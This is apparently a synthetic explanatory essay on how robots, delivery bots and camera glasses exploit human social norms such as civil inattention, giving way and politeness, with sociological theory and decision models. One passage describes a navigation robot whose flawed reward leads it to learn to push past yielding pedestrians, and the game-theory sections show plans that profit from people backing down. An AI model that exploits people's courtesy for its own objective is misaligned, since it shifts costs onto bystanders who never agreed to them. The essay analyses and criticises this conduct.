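# How AI agents in shared physical and social spaces exploit norms humans rely on

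## The unwritten rules of shared space and what it means to exploit them

People who share streets, shops and buildings with strangers get along mostly by following unwritten rules. They keep out of each other's way, answer when someone speaks to them, and assume that the person beside them means no harm. Robots, driverless cars, camera glasses and devices that listen to conversation now operate in the same places, and people extend many of the same courtesies to them, or to whoever wears them. Problems start when a courtesy depends on something true of human strangers but not of the machine.

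A resident comes home to an apartment building and finds a stranger at the locked front door with a large box in both arms. The stranger asks for help, and the resident opens the door. The resident is following several unwritten rules. People help when asked if it takes only a few seconds. They don't ask which apartment the box is for, because the question would come close to an accusation. They glance and look away rather than stare, a habit sociologists call civil inattention. If the box, the clothes and the manner all look ordinary (what the sociologist Erving Goffman called normal appearances), the resident thinks no more about it. But the resident has assumed that the stranger has business in the building, would risk some embarrassment by lying, and would hold the door some other day, and that nobody is recording the hallway.

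Now suppose the stranger is a wheeled robot that carries the same box and plays a recorded request. Some residents will let it in, as researchers found when they sent a robot to the doors of student dormitories. But this robot cannot hold the door for anyone later, and it cannot feel embarrassed. Its cameras may be sending pictures of the hallway to a company, and the resident cannot judge whoever sent it because they are somewhere else.

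A *norm* is an unwritten rule that people in a group follow and expect others to follow. That expectation makes refusal awkward. Goffman called the rules that govern conduct in each other's presence the *interaction order*. They cover such things as who yields in a doorway, how long a look may last, and what one may reasonably ask of a stranger. *Face* is the public self-image that people protect in themselves and in others, largely through politeness. The resident who does not ask about the flat protects the stranger's face and also avoids looking petty. A robot has no face to protect, but the resident still does, particularly if a neighbour is watching.

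*Default trust* is the presumption that others are honest and mean no harm unless something suggests otherwise. It saves people from checking everyone they meet. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a state of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine. A machine is trustworthy to the extent that its body, behaviour and signals support an appropriate degree of reliance. People extend default trust before they have any evidence of trustworthiness, and a friendly shape can raise their expectations of a robot that has not yet done anything.

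A *bystander* is a person affected by a device or robot who neither owns it nor chose to use it. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves use the phrase "incidentally co-present persons" for people who are present but whom designers usually overlook. In the public encounters that *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) examines, bystanders had side conversations that excluded the robot, in which they helped make sense of what it was doing and maintained its standing as a competent participant.

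### A test for exploitation

A machine exploits a norm when three things are true at once:

1. *Gain.* The machine, or the person or company behind it, benefits because people comply with the norm.
2. *Norm gap.* Something that people take for granted about the other party when they comply is false.
3. *Cost.* The people who comply bear a cost.

The list omits intention for two reasons. A pedestrian who steps into a puddle to let a robot pass gets just as wet whether or not an engineer planned it, and outsiders can observe conduct far more easily than motive. Intention matters later, when someone has to decide whom to blame.

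Anyone who is civil to a stranger in an airport lounge assumes that the stranger is only talking, and that the exchange ends when the two part. Camera glasses can make both assumptions false. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026), an opinion piece in the *Brown Political Review*, retells CNN's interview with a woman named Toluwa, who said that a man wearing smart glasses recorded her in an airport lounge, asked for her number, and posted the video although she had said she did not want it shared. The man gained material to publish, and after the video spread, strangers began to recognise Toluwa in public.

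The navigation system in *Look Further* (2026), built for robots in residential buildings, is a clear example of one that does not exploit the norm of giving way. It detects people as the robot drives and starts making room for them from 8 metres away, early enough to avoid a conflict over the corridor. If a resident presses against the wall to let the robot through, the resident loses two seconds to the owner's benefit. But someone who gives way expects the other party to do the same in return, and this robot does, so there is no norm gap, whether or not the robot has manners in any inner sense. This conclusion applies only to giving way. If the same robot quietly kept video of each resident's visitors, that would involve a separate norm and a separate gap.

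Delivery robots on pavements are a harder case. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found in its fieldwork that pedestrians typically step aside, slow down or change direction while the robot keeps its course, a pattern it calls "robot privilege". *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), for which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets, likewise describes people continually giving way to the machines. On one reading, all three conditions hold. The company gets its deliveries through, pedestrians expect the robots to take turns giving way but the robots never do, and the pedestrians lose time and take extra steps as a result.

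Robots that rely on pedestrians to make way for them may not be exploiting a norm. People also make way for prams, wheelchairs and people carrying sofas, none of whom can return the favour at the time. Perhaps the norm is that those who can move easily make room for those who can't, which would include a clumsy robot. Or perhaps no norm is involved, and pedestrians walk round a robot as they would a lamp-post. *Hello, I'm Delivering* offers some support for this second explanation. It reports that people waiting for food orders casually opened the lids of parked robots, and that pedestrians often seemed to keep more distance from other people than from robots.

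The lamp-post comparison is weaker once the robot makes demands. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, a shop owner stood in front of a delivery robot and it honked, and a honk works only on people who feel some pressure to respond. The pram comparison is stronger, but it depends on whether the robot is unable to yield or its maker just hasn't made it yield. *Look Further* suggests that yielding is feasible, at least in a corridor. One sidestep is trivial for most people but less so for someone with a walking frame, and a fleet causes a great many of them. Delivery robots therefore probably meet the test for exploitation when they could give way but don't, while it remains an open question whether they meet it when they truly can't.

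### Four routes to the same result

The same conduct on a pavement can come about in different ways, and both the blame and the remedy depend on which it was.

A company may design a product to exploit these norms. The robot's honk was a design choice, and *Is Robot Labor Labor?* describes such cues as commands that secure passage and leave the work of coordination to pedestrians. A more calculated example, if the reporting is right, is the planning at Meta, which makes the best-selling camera glasses. Collins cites internal memos, obtained by the *New York Times*, that acknowledged the safety and privacy risks of adding face recognition. Collins also cites a report that the company might introduce the feature during political tumult, when critics would be busy elsewhere. The company is responsible for its designs, and rules about the product are the obvious remedy. Designers do face a real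 problem, though, because a robot that only avoids people may stop or withdraw so often that it is useless, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out.

A user may *misuse* a device. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with the face search engine PimEyes and public databases, a combination no manufacturer sold. By Collins's account, they retrieved strangers' names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and in several cases walked up to the strangers and confirmed the details in conversation without revealing how they knew them. The user is the first to face blame and penalties, but the maker can share the blame if the device makes misuse easy. One restaurant owner realised that a customer's glasses were recording only when he noticed the tiny indicator light midway through their conversation.

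An optimising system may learn to exploit people's habit of giving way. Suppose engineers train a robot's navigation software by rewarding short trips and penalising collisions. Because pedestrians get out of the way, a robot that holds its course in training arrives sooner and still hits almost nobody, so training favours holding course. No engineer decided to take advantage of anyone, and no line of code forbids yielding, though the engineers may be to blame for not checking what the robot had learned. The reward was flawed because it left out the pedestrians' delay. Engineers can correct this by including that delay in the reward and then testing the robot among people who do not move.

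Exploitation may also be a by-product that nobody intended. Pelikan and colleagues describe self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking a road near a school while parents dropping off their children honked at them. The operators responded by starting the service after the morning rush. On the same kind of bus, safety drivers had to move parked bicycles because the vehicles could not leave their programmed route, and rip out grass that was triggering emergency stops. These cases are mild and partly involve paid staff doing odd jobs, but they show how easily an operator can fix such problems after noticing them.

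A company that learns its robots save time because people jump aside, and then keeps the setting, has in effect turned a by-product into a design choice. Outsiders can seldom tell by watching whether the behavior was designed or a by-product, because the company holds the evidence that would settle it (training rewards, internal messages, complaint logs).

### How many of these machines there are

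Pelikan and colleagues quote a draft international standard, ISO 4448, that defines a public mobile robot as a ground-based device designed to travel shared pedestrian paths "without the use of visible human assistance or physical guides". *Walking with Robots* (2026) likewise notes that such robots are portrayed as fully autonomous, needing no support from the people around them. Both descriptions leave out *accommodation work*, the stepping aside, waiting and path-clearing that people do to let a robot through.

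The best general count of robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots came second and professional cleaning robots third. Most of the hospitality robots were for guidance, information and telepresence, a group that includes the social robots that greet people in shops and lobbies. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, defined as taller than 140 centimetres, and many of their uses still need a remote human operator. Consumer robot sales were much higher, at almost 34.2 million. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

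Most of these machines never operate around passers-by. According to IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*, the most important class of transport robot in 2024 worked indoors, away from public traffic. The federation's headline figures do not count pavement delivery robots separately, so the number of machines in the disputed case above is uncertain.

Robotaxis are easier to count, at least those run by Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to regulatory data. The same data, analysed in *Waymo's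 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), indicate that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so other road users are often making room for an empty car.

Camera glasses have spread fastest. Meta and its manufacturing partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, bringing the total since October 2023 to around 9 million, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025*. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that worldwide shipments of AI glasses rose 263% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. About 96% of those glasses had no display, and Meta made 94% of the ones without a display. IDC (2026) forecasts about 13.6 million pairs without displays for all of 2026. Growth has since shown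 signs of slowing, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

Listening devices (pendants, meeting note-takers, home speakers, phone apps that transcribe whatever is said nearby) are hard to count, partly because many are just software on phones people already owned. They are examples of *ambient AI*, which senses and acts in the background of a place or conversation without anyone addressing it each time.

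### Users, bystanders and the available evidence

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people actually want, within limits those people would accept. This definition doesn't specify which people count, and the easiest answer for a developer is the customer.

A device can work as intended and satisfy its user while harming a bystander. Collins describes a Manhattan restaurant worker who discovered that a video from a customer's Meta glasses had drawn more than two million views on TikTok. He had not realised that the customer was filming, and he was so uncomfortable afterwards that he stopped working front-of-house. In Collins's view, American recording law also overlooks bystanders. Federal law generally requires the consent of one participant in a conversation, and some states require the consent of all, but glasses in a subway car capture dozens of people who aren't talking to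 the wearer. Pagliarani and colleagues include bystanders in their definition of trustworthiness, which is a more demanding standard than satisfying the user alone and seems the right one for a machine in a public place.

The evidence on how agents exploit norms comes from several kinds of work, each with limits. Sociological theory helps identify what people take for granted when they comply, and therefore where to look for a norm gap, but Goffman and others developed it by observing how humans deal with each other. Formal models can show when an agent benefits from holding course and when it no longer does, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about behaviour. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by having a robot and a person make the same request, though a staged request provides little evidence of how often such things happen in everyday life.

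Field observation and video show what people do but not why, so the field study in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) added interviews. For much of that deployment, most passers-by walked past the robot without noticing it, so the encounters it describes came from a minority. Surveys and interviews show what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they do when a friend turns up wearing the glasses. A well-documented case report can establish that a harm occurred, but not how often it happens, and the claims in a lawsuit remain allegations until a court or an admission confirms them. Prototypes such as the corridor robot in *Look Further* test whether a machine can follow a norm and still do its job, but only in the buildings where they have been tried.

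## What sociology says these norms assume about the other party

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), Goffman described three ways strangers can treat each other when they pass on the street. They can stare, act as if nobody were there, or glance and then look away. Goffman considered staring and ignoring improper because both treat the other as a "non-person", either something to examine or something beneath notice. Glancing and then looking away, which he called civil inattention, acknowledges that a person is there and then leaves them in peace.

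Arminen and Heino (2023), in *Civil inattention*, quote Goffman's account of how passers-by eye each other until they are about eight feet apart and then lower their eyes, in "a kind of dimming of lights". By looking away, each shows that they have no special curiosity about the other and no designs on them. People are also expected to earn this inattention by not drawing attention to themselves, so they speak quietly, avoid catching others' eyes and perhaps hide behind a newspaper.

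Civil inattention requires people to restrain their curiosity about someone in front of them and to let that person see the restraint. Sharon and Koops (2021), in *The ethics of inattention*, argue that this visibility separates it from related ideas such as discretion, which for the sociologist Georg Simmel meant not finding out more about people than they choose to reveal. Someone can be discreet in this sense without anyone knowing.

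Time's *Sociology* gives the example of a visitor in an office whose host takes a phone call. The visitor gazes out of the window or makes a show of lighting a cigarette, but still hears half the conversation. So long before smart devices, people could appear inattentive while still taking things in, especially sound, since they can turn their eyes away but not their ears. This is presumably tolerable because the visitor will soon forget most of the call and would be embarrassed to repeat it.

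### How much people need to see

In 2017, Arminen and Heino timed people's glances, which Goffman had not done. They hid a GoPro camera on the chest of a woman who walked a planned route through a Finnish city centre. They then randomly selected 100 passings for each of the three outfits she wore and timed the looks she received to a hundredth of a second. They counted a look as civil if it lasted up to about two steps, or roughly half a second, and as a stare if it lasted more than a second. In between they placed "intensified" looks, which lasted slightly too long or came from very close by.

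When the woman wore everyday clothes, 46 of the 100 passers-by gave her one brief glance and 2 gave her two. Three looked for too long or from too close. The other 49 did not look at her.

On Goffman's account, some of those 49 should have seemed rude, but neither the woman nor the assistant who followed her found anything odd about them. Arminen and Heino conclude that people can steer around each other and respect each other's space using only peripheral vision. In about 2,000 recorded passings, only one person conspicuously avoided looking. Most of the glances were also too short to reassure anyone. The median single civil glance across the three outfits lasted 0.06 seconds, which may give the other person a vague sense that someone looked but is too short for eye contact.

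Pedestrians therefore probably don't need a sign of respect from every stranger. They may only assume that they would notice if someone were paying them close attention. The study cannot confirm this, because nobody interviewed the passers-by, and the two people who found it normal to receive no glance both worked on the research. But such an assumption would explain why half the people on the street can skip the ritual without offending anyone, while a one-second stare stands out.

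### When a camera looks away

Sharon and Koops ask what happens to civil inattention on a tram when a passenger who has hardly looked at you may have photographed you and may be searching for your face in a database. The passenger can point a phone camera where they couldn't look without giving offence. A snapshot on its own captures only what you are doing at that moment, but face recognition connects it to your past, so a stranger who sees you in a pressed shirt can also find photos from last week's beach party.

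More importantly, face recognition leaves the passenger with no way to show a lack of interest. People who move their eyes away have stopped looking, but people who move a camera away may already have a picture to study later, and you cannot tell whether they do. This also hurts passengers who took no picture, because they can't prove it by turning their heads.

Sharon and Koops argue that the intrusion remains even if the software finds the wrong person or fails to connect. They discuss the philosopher Jeffrey Johnson's example of a man whose doctor peeps at him through his bathroom window. She has already seen him undressed and is often a guest in the house, so she learns nothing new, yet he has good reason to object. Laws that treat privacy purely as control over information miss this harm. They also rely largely on the person being watched to find out who holds the data and exercise rights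 over it, which is hard against a company and nearly hopeless against a stranger on a tram. Wearing a balaclava or camouflage make-up would attract the attention the wearer wants to avoid. Sharon and Koops would place the main duty on whoever holds the camera. They suggest aids such as a visible lens cover, though they admit they don't know whether these would work.

Sharon and Koops make a conceptual argument, and the Finnish measurements count against one part of it. They hold that civil inattention requires a visible sign of disinterest, but half the pedestrians gave no such sign and nobody minded. The argument still holds if it depends instead on whether people can detect a stare. People can do without a reassuring glance as long as they could notice someone staring, but a camera lets someone stare unnoticed.

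The article is about phones, which people have to hold up to take a picture. Camera glasses point wherever the wearer looks, so the brief, polite glance that Goffman described is enough to photograph someone. Face recognition in commercial glasses would let the same glance start a search for that person's identity.

### Looking ordinary

People also judge whether they need to pay attention at all. *Goffman back in town* (Brighenti and Pavoni, 2022) quotes *Relations in Public* (1971), in which Goffman wrote that people and animals either go calmly about their business or, when something alarms them, prepare to attack or flee. Normal appearances are the signs that it is safe to carry on "with only peripheral attention" to the surroundings. People pick up these signs by scanning, a quick visual check of who is nearby. They also give them to others by making their own intentions easy to read,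 which Goffman called externalisation. For example, a man waiting outside a school might look at his watch more often than he needs to, so that parents can see he is waiting for someone.

Goffman pointed out an obvious weakness in this system. Anyone who wants to watch, rob or deceive a person has a reason to learn what looks normal to that person and imitate it. The people this system is supposed to expose can therefore hide behind normal appearances, which are least reliable when someone most depends on them.

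Goffman thought most people can walk home safely partly because those with a motive seldom think of such schemes, and those who are willing lack the information to carry them out. They don't know who has what they want, or what the people they do know could lose. A person's security therefore depends in part on "the right information" not being "in the wrong hands". Confidence tricksters have always been able to fake an ordinary appearance, but they had to find their victims first. The Harvard students with the face-searching glasses removed this obstacle, because they could look up anyone they passed.

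Goffman also thought that people can ignore most of their surroundings only because they believe nobody has arranged them to help or harm them. Someone passing an unfamiliar lamp-post, for example, assumes it is only there to light the street. Companies decide how ordinary, friendly or noticeable their robots and glasses should look. Most of these decisions are harmless, but a product's ordinary look is weak evidence that nobody wants anything from the people around it.

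People also can't check a machine the way they check each other. In the passage in New Learning Online's *Goffman on the Presentation of Self*, Goffman describes how people compare what someone controls, such as their words, with what they think the person can't control. A stranger may claim to live in the building while their voice shakes. Goffman knew that people fake these signs too, which leads to a cycle of concealment and discovery. A recorded voice shakes only if somebody wants it to. A robot's motor noise or sudden stops may still reveal something, but few passers-by have learned to interpret them.

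### What happened when the walker looked unusual

Arminen and Heino's other two outfits show how much civil inattention depends on looking normal. Arminen got the idea from a walk with a friend who has to cover up against sunlight and sometimes wore a niqab to do it. The friend seemed to attract strange looks, but Arminen wasn't sure whether he was imagining them. In the experiment, the same woman walked the same streets in dark sunglasses and a sun hat that covered her face, and then in an abaya and niqab.

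| How passers-by looked (% of 100 passings) | Everyday clothes | Sun hat | Niqab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look | 49 | 28 | 18 |
| One or two brief glances | 48 | 27 | 34 |
| Intensified look | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| Stare of more than a second | 1 | 31 | 33 |

Arminen and Heino describe this as a tenfold increase in breaches of civil inattention. Their figures show a larger increase, from 3% in the everyday condition to 45% with the sun hat and 48% with the niqab. The everyday condition had only three breaches, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

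Reactions to the sun hat and the niqab did not differ significantly. Arminen and Heino take this to mean that people were reacting to an unusual appearance rather than to religion. They may be right, but 100 passings per outfit could easily miss a moderate difference, and the niqab did attract more open stares in which the passer-by turned their head (20% against 14%). No passer-by's face showed clear hostility. All the results come from one woman in one city, and the researchers left out children, crowded spots and anyone using a phone.

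To study how strangers refrain from watching each other, the researchers secretly filmed about 2,000 strangers and measured their eye movements. The passers-by relied on the assumption under study, that close attention would be visible, and during the experiment it was false. The woman drew long stares in the niqab and the sun hat, but probably nobody saw the lens on her chest. Finnish law allows filming in public places, and the researchers excluded children, kept everyone anonymous and argued that asking for consent would have ruined the data. The harm to each person was probably tiny. But the experiment still met two parts of the test for exploitation, a gain and a norm gap, with only a cheap camera and normal appearances.

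### Rules that bind both sides

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, gave trust an unusual meaning in a 1963 paper, *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions*. In Garfinkel's sense, two people trust each other when they act on the rules of the situation and each takes for granted that the rules apply whatever either of them wants, that the rules bind the other person too, and that the other person expects the same in return. Two chess players can trust each other in this sense even if they dislike each other.

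Garfinkel looked for these expectations by having students break them, a method now known as the breaching experiment. In one experiment, a student invited someone to play noughts and crosses and to move first. The student then rubbed out the other player's mark, put it in a different square and made their own move, without hinting that this was unusual. About three-quarters of the players objected or demanded an explanation. Those who kept treating it as noughts and crosses were the most disturbed, while those who decided it was a joke or a new game stayed fairly calm. In another exercise, students asked acquaintances to explain clear remarks. One woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre. When her acquaintance asked what she meant, she was stunned for a moment and then replied angrily that a flat tyre is a flat tyre.

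These were closer to classroom demonstrations than to controlled experiments, but they show that when someone breaks a rule, people want a reason and expect the other person to know they should give one. A robot can follow a rule without expecting anything of anyone, which hardly matters while everything goes smoothly. When it blocks a doorway, the people behind it want an explanation, and often nobody is there to give one. Some will decide, as the calmer players did, that this is a different game with different rules. That might be why people felt free to lift the lids of parked delivery robots, though few would open a courier's bag.

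Goffman described how people deal with smaller offences. Brighenti and Pavoni quote his remark that public life consists of "settings for racing through versions in miniature of the entire judicial process". If someone steps on a stranger's foot, for example, the stranger winces, the offender apologises, and the stranger says it's nothing. Offence, accusation, penalty and repair take about three seconds, which saves people from arguing over every minor offence. The procedure works because the offender is present and would feel uncomfortable saying nothing. A robot can play a recorded apology, but nobody has felt the rebuke, and whoever could change the robot's behaviour may never hear of the incident.

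Brighenti and Pavoni believe that technology and law are taking over much of this work in cities generally. When someone orders food through an app, for instance, the transaction is largely over before the courier arrives, so the two people have less to settle at the door. They also suggest that people who seldom handle awkward encounters get worse at it and find them more stressful. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it.

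### What it costs to ask

A request puts the *face* of both people at risk. In an essay on how people protect face, Goffman distinguished a "working" acceptance of the other person from a real one. The resident at the apartment door gives the stranger with the box a working acceptance, going along with the stranger's story without necessarily believing it.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this idea into a theory of politeness, published in 1978 and as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987. They divide face into two wants. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish that others not get in one's way. A request mainly threatens the hearer's negative face, and Brown and Levinson express the weight of the threat as a sum:

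*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how large an imposition their culture considers the request. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. If a stranger (*D* = 4) with no special reason to fear the resident (*P* = 1) asks them to open a door (*R* = 1), the three values add up to a weight of 6. If the stranger asks to borrow the resident's car (*R* = 5), the weight is 10. These numbers only rank requests, because social distance has no unit of measurement. The theory predicts that as the weight rises, speakers move from a blunt demand to friendliness, then to deference and apology, then to hints, and finally to not asking.

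Brown and Levinson argue that people cooperate in maintaining face because each person's face is vulnerable to the other. A stranger who asks for help risks refusal and some embarrassment, and so asks only when it seems worth it. This restraint protects people from many requests. A company that sends out robots with a recorded request runs no such risk at the door, and it can have them deferentially ask a thousand residents a day.

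The resident may also miscalculate the sum. Opening a door is a small imposition, but if the robot's cameras record the hallway, *R* is larger than it appears. The resident has then agreed to a large request, thinking it was a small one. *P* can also be larger than it appears, because a resident who speaks to the robot as an equal may really be dealing with their landlord.

### What each norm takes for granted

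The table lists what people assume about the other party when they follow the main norms, and how a machine or the organisation behind it can violate those assumptions. Goffman, Garfinkel, and Brown and Levinson wrote about people, so the right-hand column extends their work.

| Norm | What people assume about the other party | How a machine can fail the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Glance and look away | Close attention is visible and ends when the eyes move on | A camera can record during a glance, and someone can study the picture later |
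| Overlook what you can't help seeing or hearing | Human memory fades and stays in one head | A recording does not fade, and software can search it and link it to a name |
| Treat ordinary-looking things as harmless | Nobody has arranged this ordinary look to get something from me | A company chooses what the product looks like and what it reveals |
| Help when someone asks | The person asking is vulnerable too, and so asks sparingly | A recorded request costs the sender no embarrassment |
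| Give way | The other party will also give way, now or another day | A robot may hold its course every time |
| Accept an apology and move on | The offender is exposed to embarrassment or sanction and may do better | Those responsible are elsewhere, and the apology may change nothing |
| Presume honesty | The same rules bind us both, and I can ask for an explanation | The machine may behave correctly without anyone present to answer for it |

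A machine can meet all of these assumptions. The corridor robot in *Look Further*, for instance, gives way. A machine can also appear to meet an assumption without meeting it. Engineers have programmed robots to show civil inattention by turning away, but a robot that turns its head and keeps filming only appears to have stopped watching.

Camera glasses are a mixed case because a person wears them. The wearer can lose face, could return a favour and might well blush if challenged. But this restrains the wearer only if somebody notices the camera, so the other protections are also weaker when people can't see that they are being recorded.

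### Who the norms protect

Critics objected that Goffman's account of manners left out power long before anyone applied it to machines. Smith and Jacobsen, in *Misgivings about Goffman*, trace the objection to the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who in 1970 accused Goffman of treating encounters as if they took place outside history and institutions, and so of accepting existing inequalities. Goffman jokingly answered that anyone who wanted to wake people up to their true interests had a lot to do, because they slept very deeply, and that he merely intended to "sneak in and watch the way the people snore". Charles Edgley and Ronny Turner replied in 1984 that critics were blaming Goffman for the society he described.

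Edgley and Turner have a point, since describing a rule doesn't endorse it. Goffman discussed the "hate stares" that white Southerners directed at Black people, and thought people had to earn civil inattention by behaving properly. But Gouldner's objection still matters for anyone who uses these norms as a standard. Sharon and Koops concede that Goffman never asked who decides which people deserve inattention. The woman in the Finnish study behaved identically in all three outfits but received much less civil inattention in two of them. Arminen and Heino also cite a campus study by Miles Patterson in which women received four times as many looks from passers-by as men. According to Brighenti and Pavoni, people whom others see as a risk, such as Arab minorities in cities worried about terrorism, have to work harder to show they mean no harm.

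This changes the comparison between machines and people. Someone whom strangers stare at every day loses less when a machine disrupts civil inattention, because they had less of it already. They might prefer a delivery robot that doesn't stare. But someone who already has to prove their innocence to passers-by has more to fear from a camera that can attach a name to their face. Inattention can also do harm. Sharon and Koops acknowledge the long-standing feminist argument that respect for privacy has helped conceal the abuse of women, and a neighbour who overhears abuse through the wall and politely ignores it is following the norm.

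The norms also vary from place to place. Sharon and Koops expect civil inattention to differ between Mediterranean and Nordic societies, and between day and night. Brown and Levinson claimed that their theory was universal, but the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in 1988 that politeness in Japanese is more about recognising one's position relative to others than about protecting one's freedom from interference. Her objection concerns what face consists of, so Brown and Levinson can't fully answer it by giving *D*, *P* and *R* different values in different cultures. Norms also vary within a city. Brighenti and Pavoni describe research by Margarethe Kusenbach on neighbours, who greet each other, help out and keep an eye on each other's property. A stranger in the street would find all of this forward. In an apartment building, then, the resident at the door might be entitled to ask which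 flat the box is for. Before applying the table to a new setting, a designer needs to check which rules people there follow.

### Whether the norms cover robots at all

Another objection is that a robot isn't a participant in social life, so people make no assumptions about it that could turn out false. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this objection in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, addressed to engineers who study trust in robots. They describe trust between people as a mutual commitment in which the person who trusts submits to the other's judgement, the other could betray them for gain, and each can make claims on how the other should behave. A robot meets none of these conditions. It can disappoint someone by breaking down, but it cannot betray them, and it would be odd to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve. A sociologist might therefore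 say that engineers who try to measure trust in robots are really measuring reliance, the same attitude people have towards a sturdy ladder.

Wacquez and colleagues propose a broader idea of trust as a way of engaging with a situation before thinking about it, which saves effort and can apply to objects. They also cite studies in which people expected proper conduct from robots and reacted to a breach much as they would with a person. Many of those studies used scripted scenarios, often in online videos, so they are limited evidence of how people react in a street.

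Whether people "really" trust the robot matters less for the question of exploitation. When a resident opens the door out of habit, the robot films the hallway whether the resident trusted it or merely relied on it. The objection has more force where people treat a robot as they would a lamp-post, but almost no force for camera glasses, because the wearer is a human being to whom all the usual rules apply.

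The claim that a robot cannot betray anyone also leaves out its owner. Wacquez and colleagues note that research on social robots has almost entirely neglected trust in the institutions that design, build and deploy them. A company whose staff the resident has never met can have interests opposed to the resident's, know that residents open doors out of politeness, and decide to profit from that politeness. This meets the condition that betrayal be possible.

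## Formal models of machines that profit when people give way

Two people approach a narrow passage from opposite ends, and only one can go through at a time. Each wants to go first but would rather wait than collide. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

In each of the game's two stable outcomes, one person goes, the other waits, and neither would gain by changing course alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If both know that one of them never yields, the other waits to avoid a collision. In a textbook version, a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the opponent watches. People are rarely that committed, because someone who barges through doorways gets glared at and may later need a favour from a neighbour they pushed past. A robot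 programmed to hold its course is committed from the start, and people have reason to yield once they realise this.

### How much the pedestrian's time has to count

A robot with no ill will can behave the same way if it minimises its own delay and accurately estimates how often people yield. Suppose it meets a pedestrian in the passage and would lose 3 seconds by waiting. If it pushes on, it loses no time when the pedestrian yields, but it must brake and lose 4 seconds when the pedestrian keeps coming. When 90% of pedestrians yield, pushing on delays the robot by an average of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds, so it pushes on.

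It leaves out the 3 seconds that each yielding pedestrian loses. If the designer counts those seconds too, the expected loss from pushing on is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1, and the robot waits. The margin is narrow because somebody loses at least 3 seconds either way, and only the occasional braking makes pushing on worse than waiting.

A designer can also count the pedestrian's time at some fraction or multiple of the robot's. If that weight is *w*, the weighted total is 0.4 + 2.7*w* for pushing on and still 3 for waiting.

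| Weight on the pedestrian's time (*w*) | Cost of pushing on | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Pushes on |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | Pushes on |
| 0.9 | 2.83 | Pushes on |
| 1 | 3.10 | Waits |
| 2 | 5.80 | Waits |

A designer who values a pedestrian's time half as much as the robot's therefore gets the same pushy robot as one who ignores pedestrians altogether. The robot's behavior doesn't change until the weight on the pedestrian's time passes about 0.96.

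The threshold is lower for people who move with difficulty. If someone with a walking frame needs 8 seconds to get out of the way, the robot waits once the weight on that person's time reaches about 0.36, provided it can recognise the walking frame. The more reliably people give way, the more weight their time needs before the robot stops taking advantage of their courtesy. If only half of pedestrians yielded, a weight of 0.67 would be enough to make the robot wait. With a weight of zero, it waits only when fewer than a quarter of people yield, so a single pedestrian who stands firm changes almost nothing.

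Even with equal weight, the robot would sometimes push on. If it were carrying urgent medicine, and the penalty was 6 for waiting and 3.1 for pushing on, pushing on would be the better choice. Most people would accept that, as they do with an ambulance.

### Planning around a driver's reaction

The best-known formal version of this reasoning appears in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which starts from the observation that a self-driving car's movements change what nearby drivers do. Most planning software at the time predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues had the car predict how a driver would respond to each action it might take, then choose the plan that worked out best for the car.

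Let *r* be the car's plan and *h* the human driver's plan. *R* measures how good the combination is for the car, and *H* how good it is for the driver. The calculation has two layers:

*ĥ*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *H*(*r*, *h*)

chosen plan = the *r* that maximises *R*(*r*, *ĥ*(*r*))

The inner layer computes the driver's best response to a given plan, and the outer layer searches for the plan whose best response gives the car the best outcome. Suppose the car has to move into a lane where someone is driving. If it merges just in front, the driver's best response is to brake to avoid a crash, and the car gets ahead. If it merges behind, the driver carries on and the car loses time. The car therefore starts to merge in front, carrying out the first step of that plan, then observes what happens and plans again.

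The researchers estimated *H* through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what drivers seem to value from recordings of their driving. The model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that letting each side try to influence the other would make the problem intractable and leave many possible equilibria. But the simplification also puts the car in the position of the driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, because the human in the model never tries to make the car back down.

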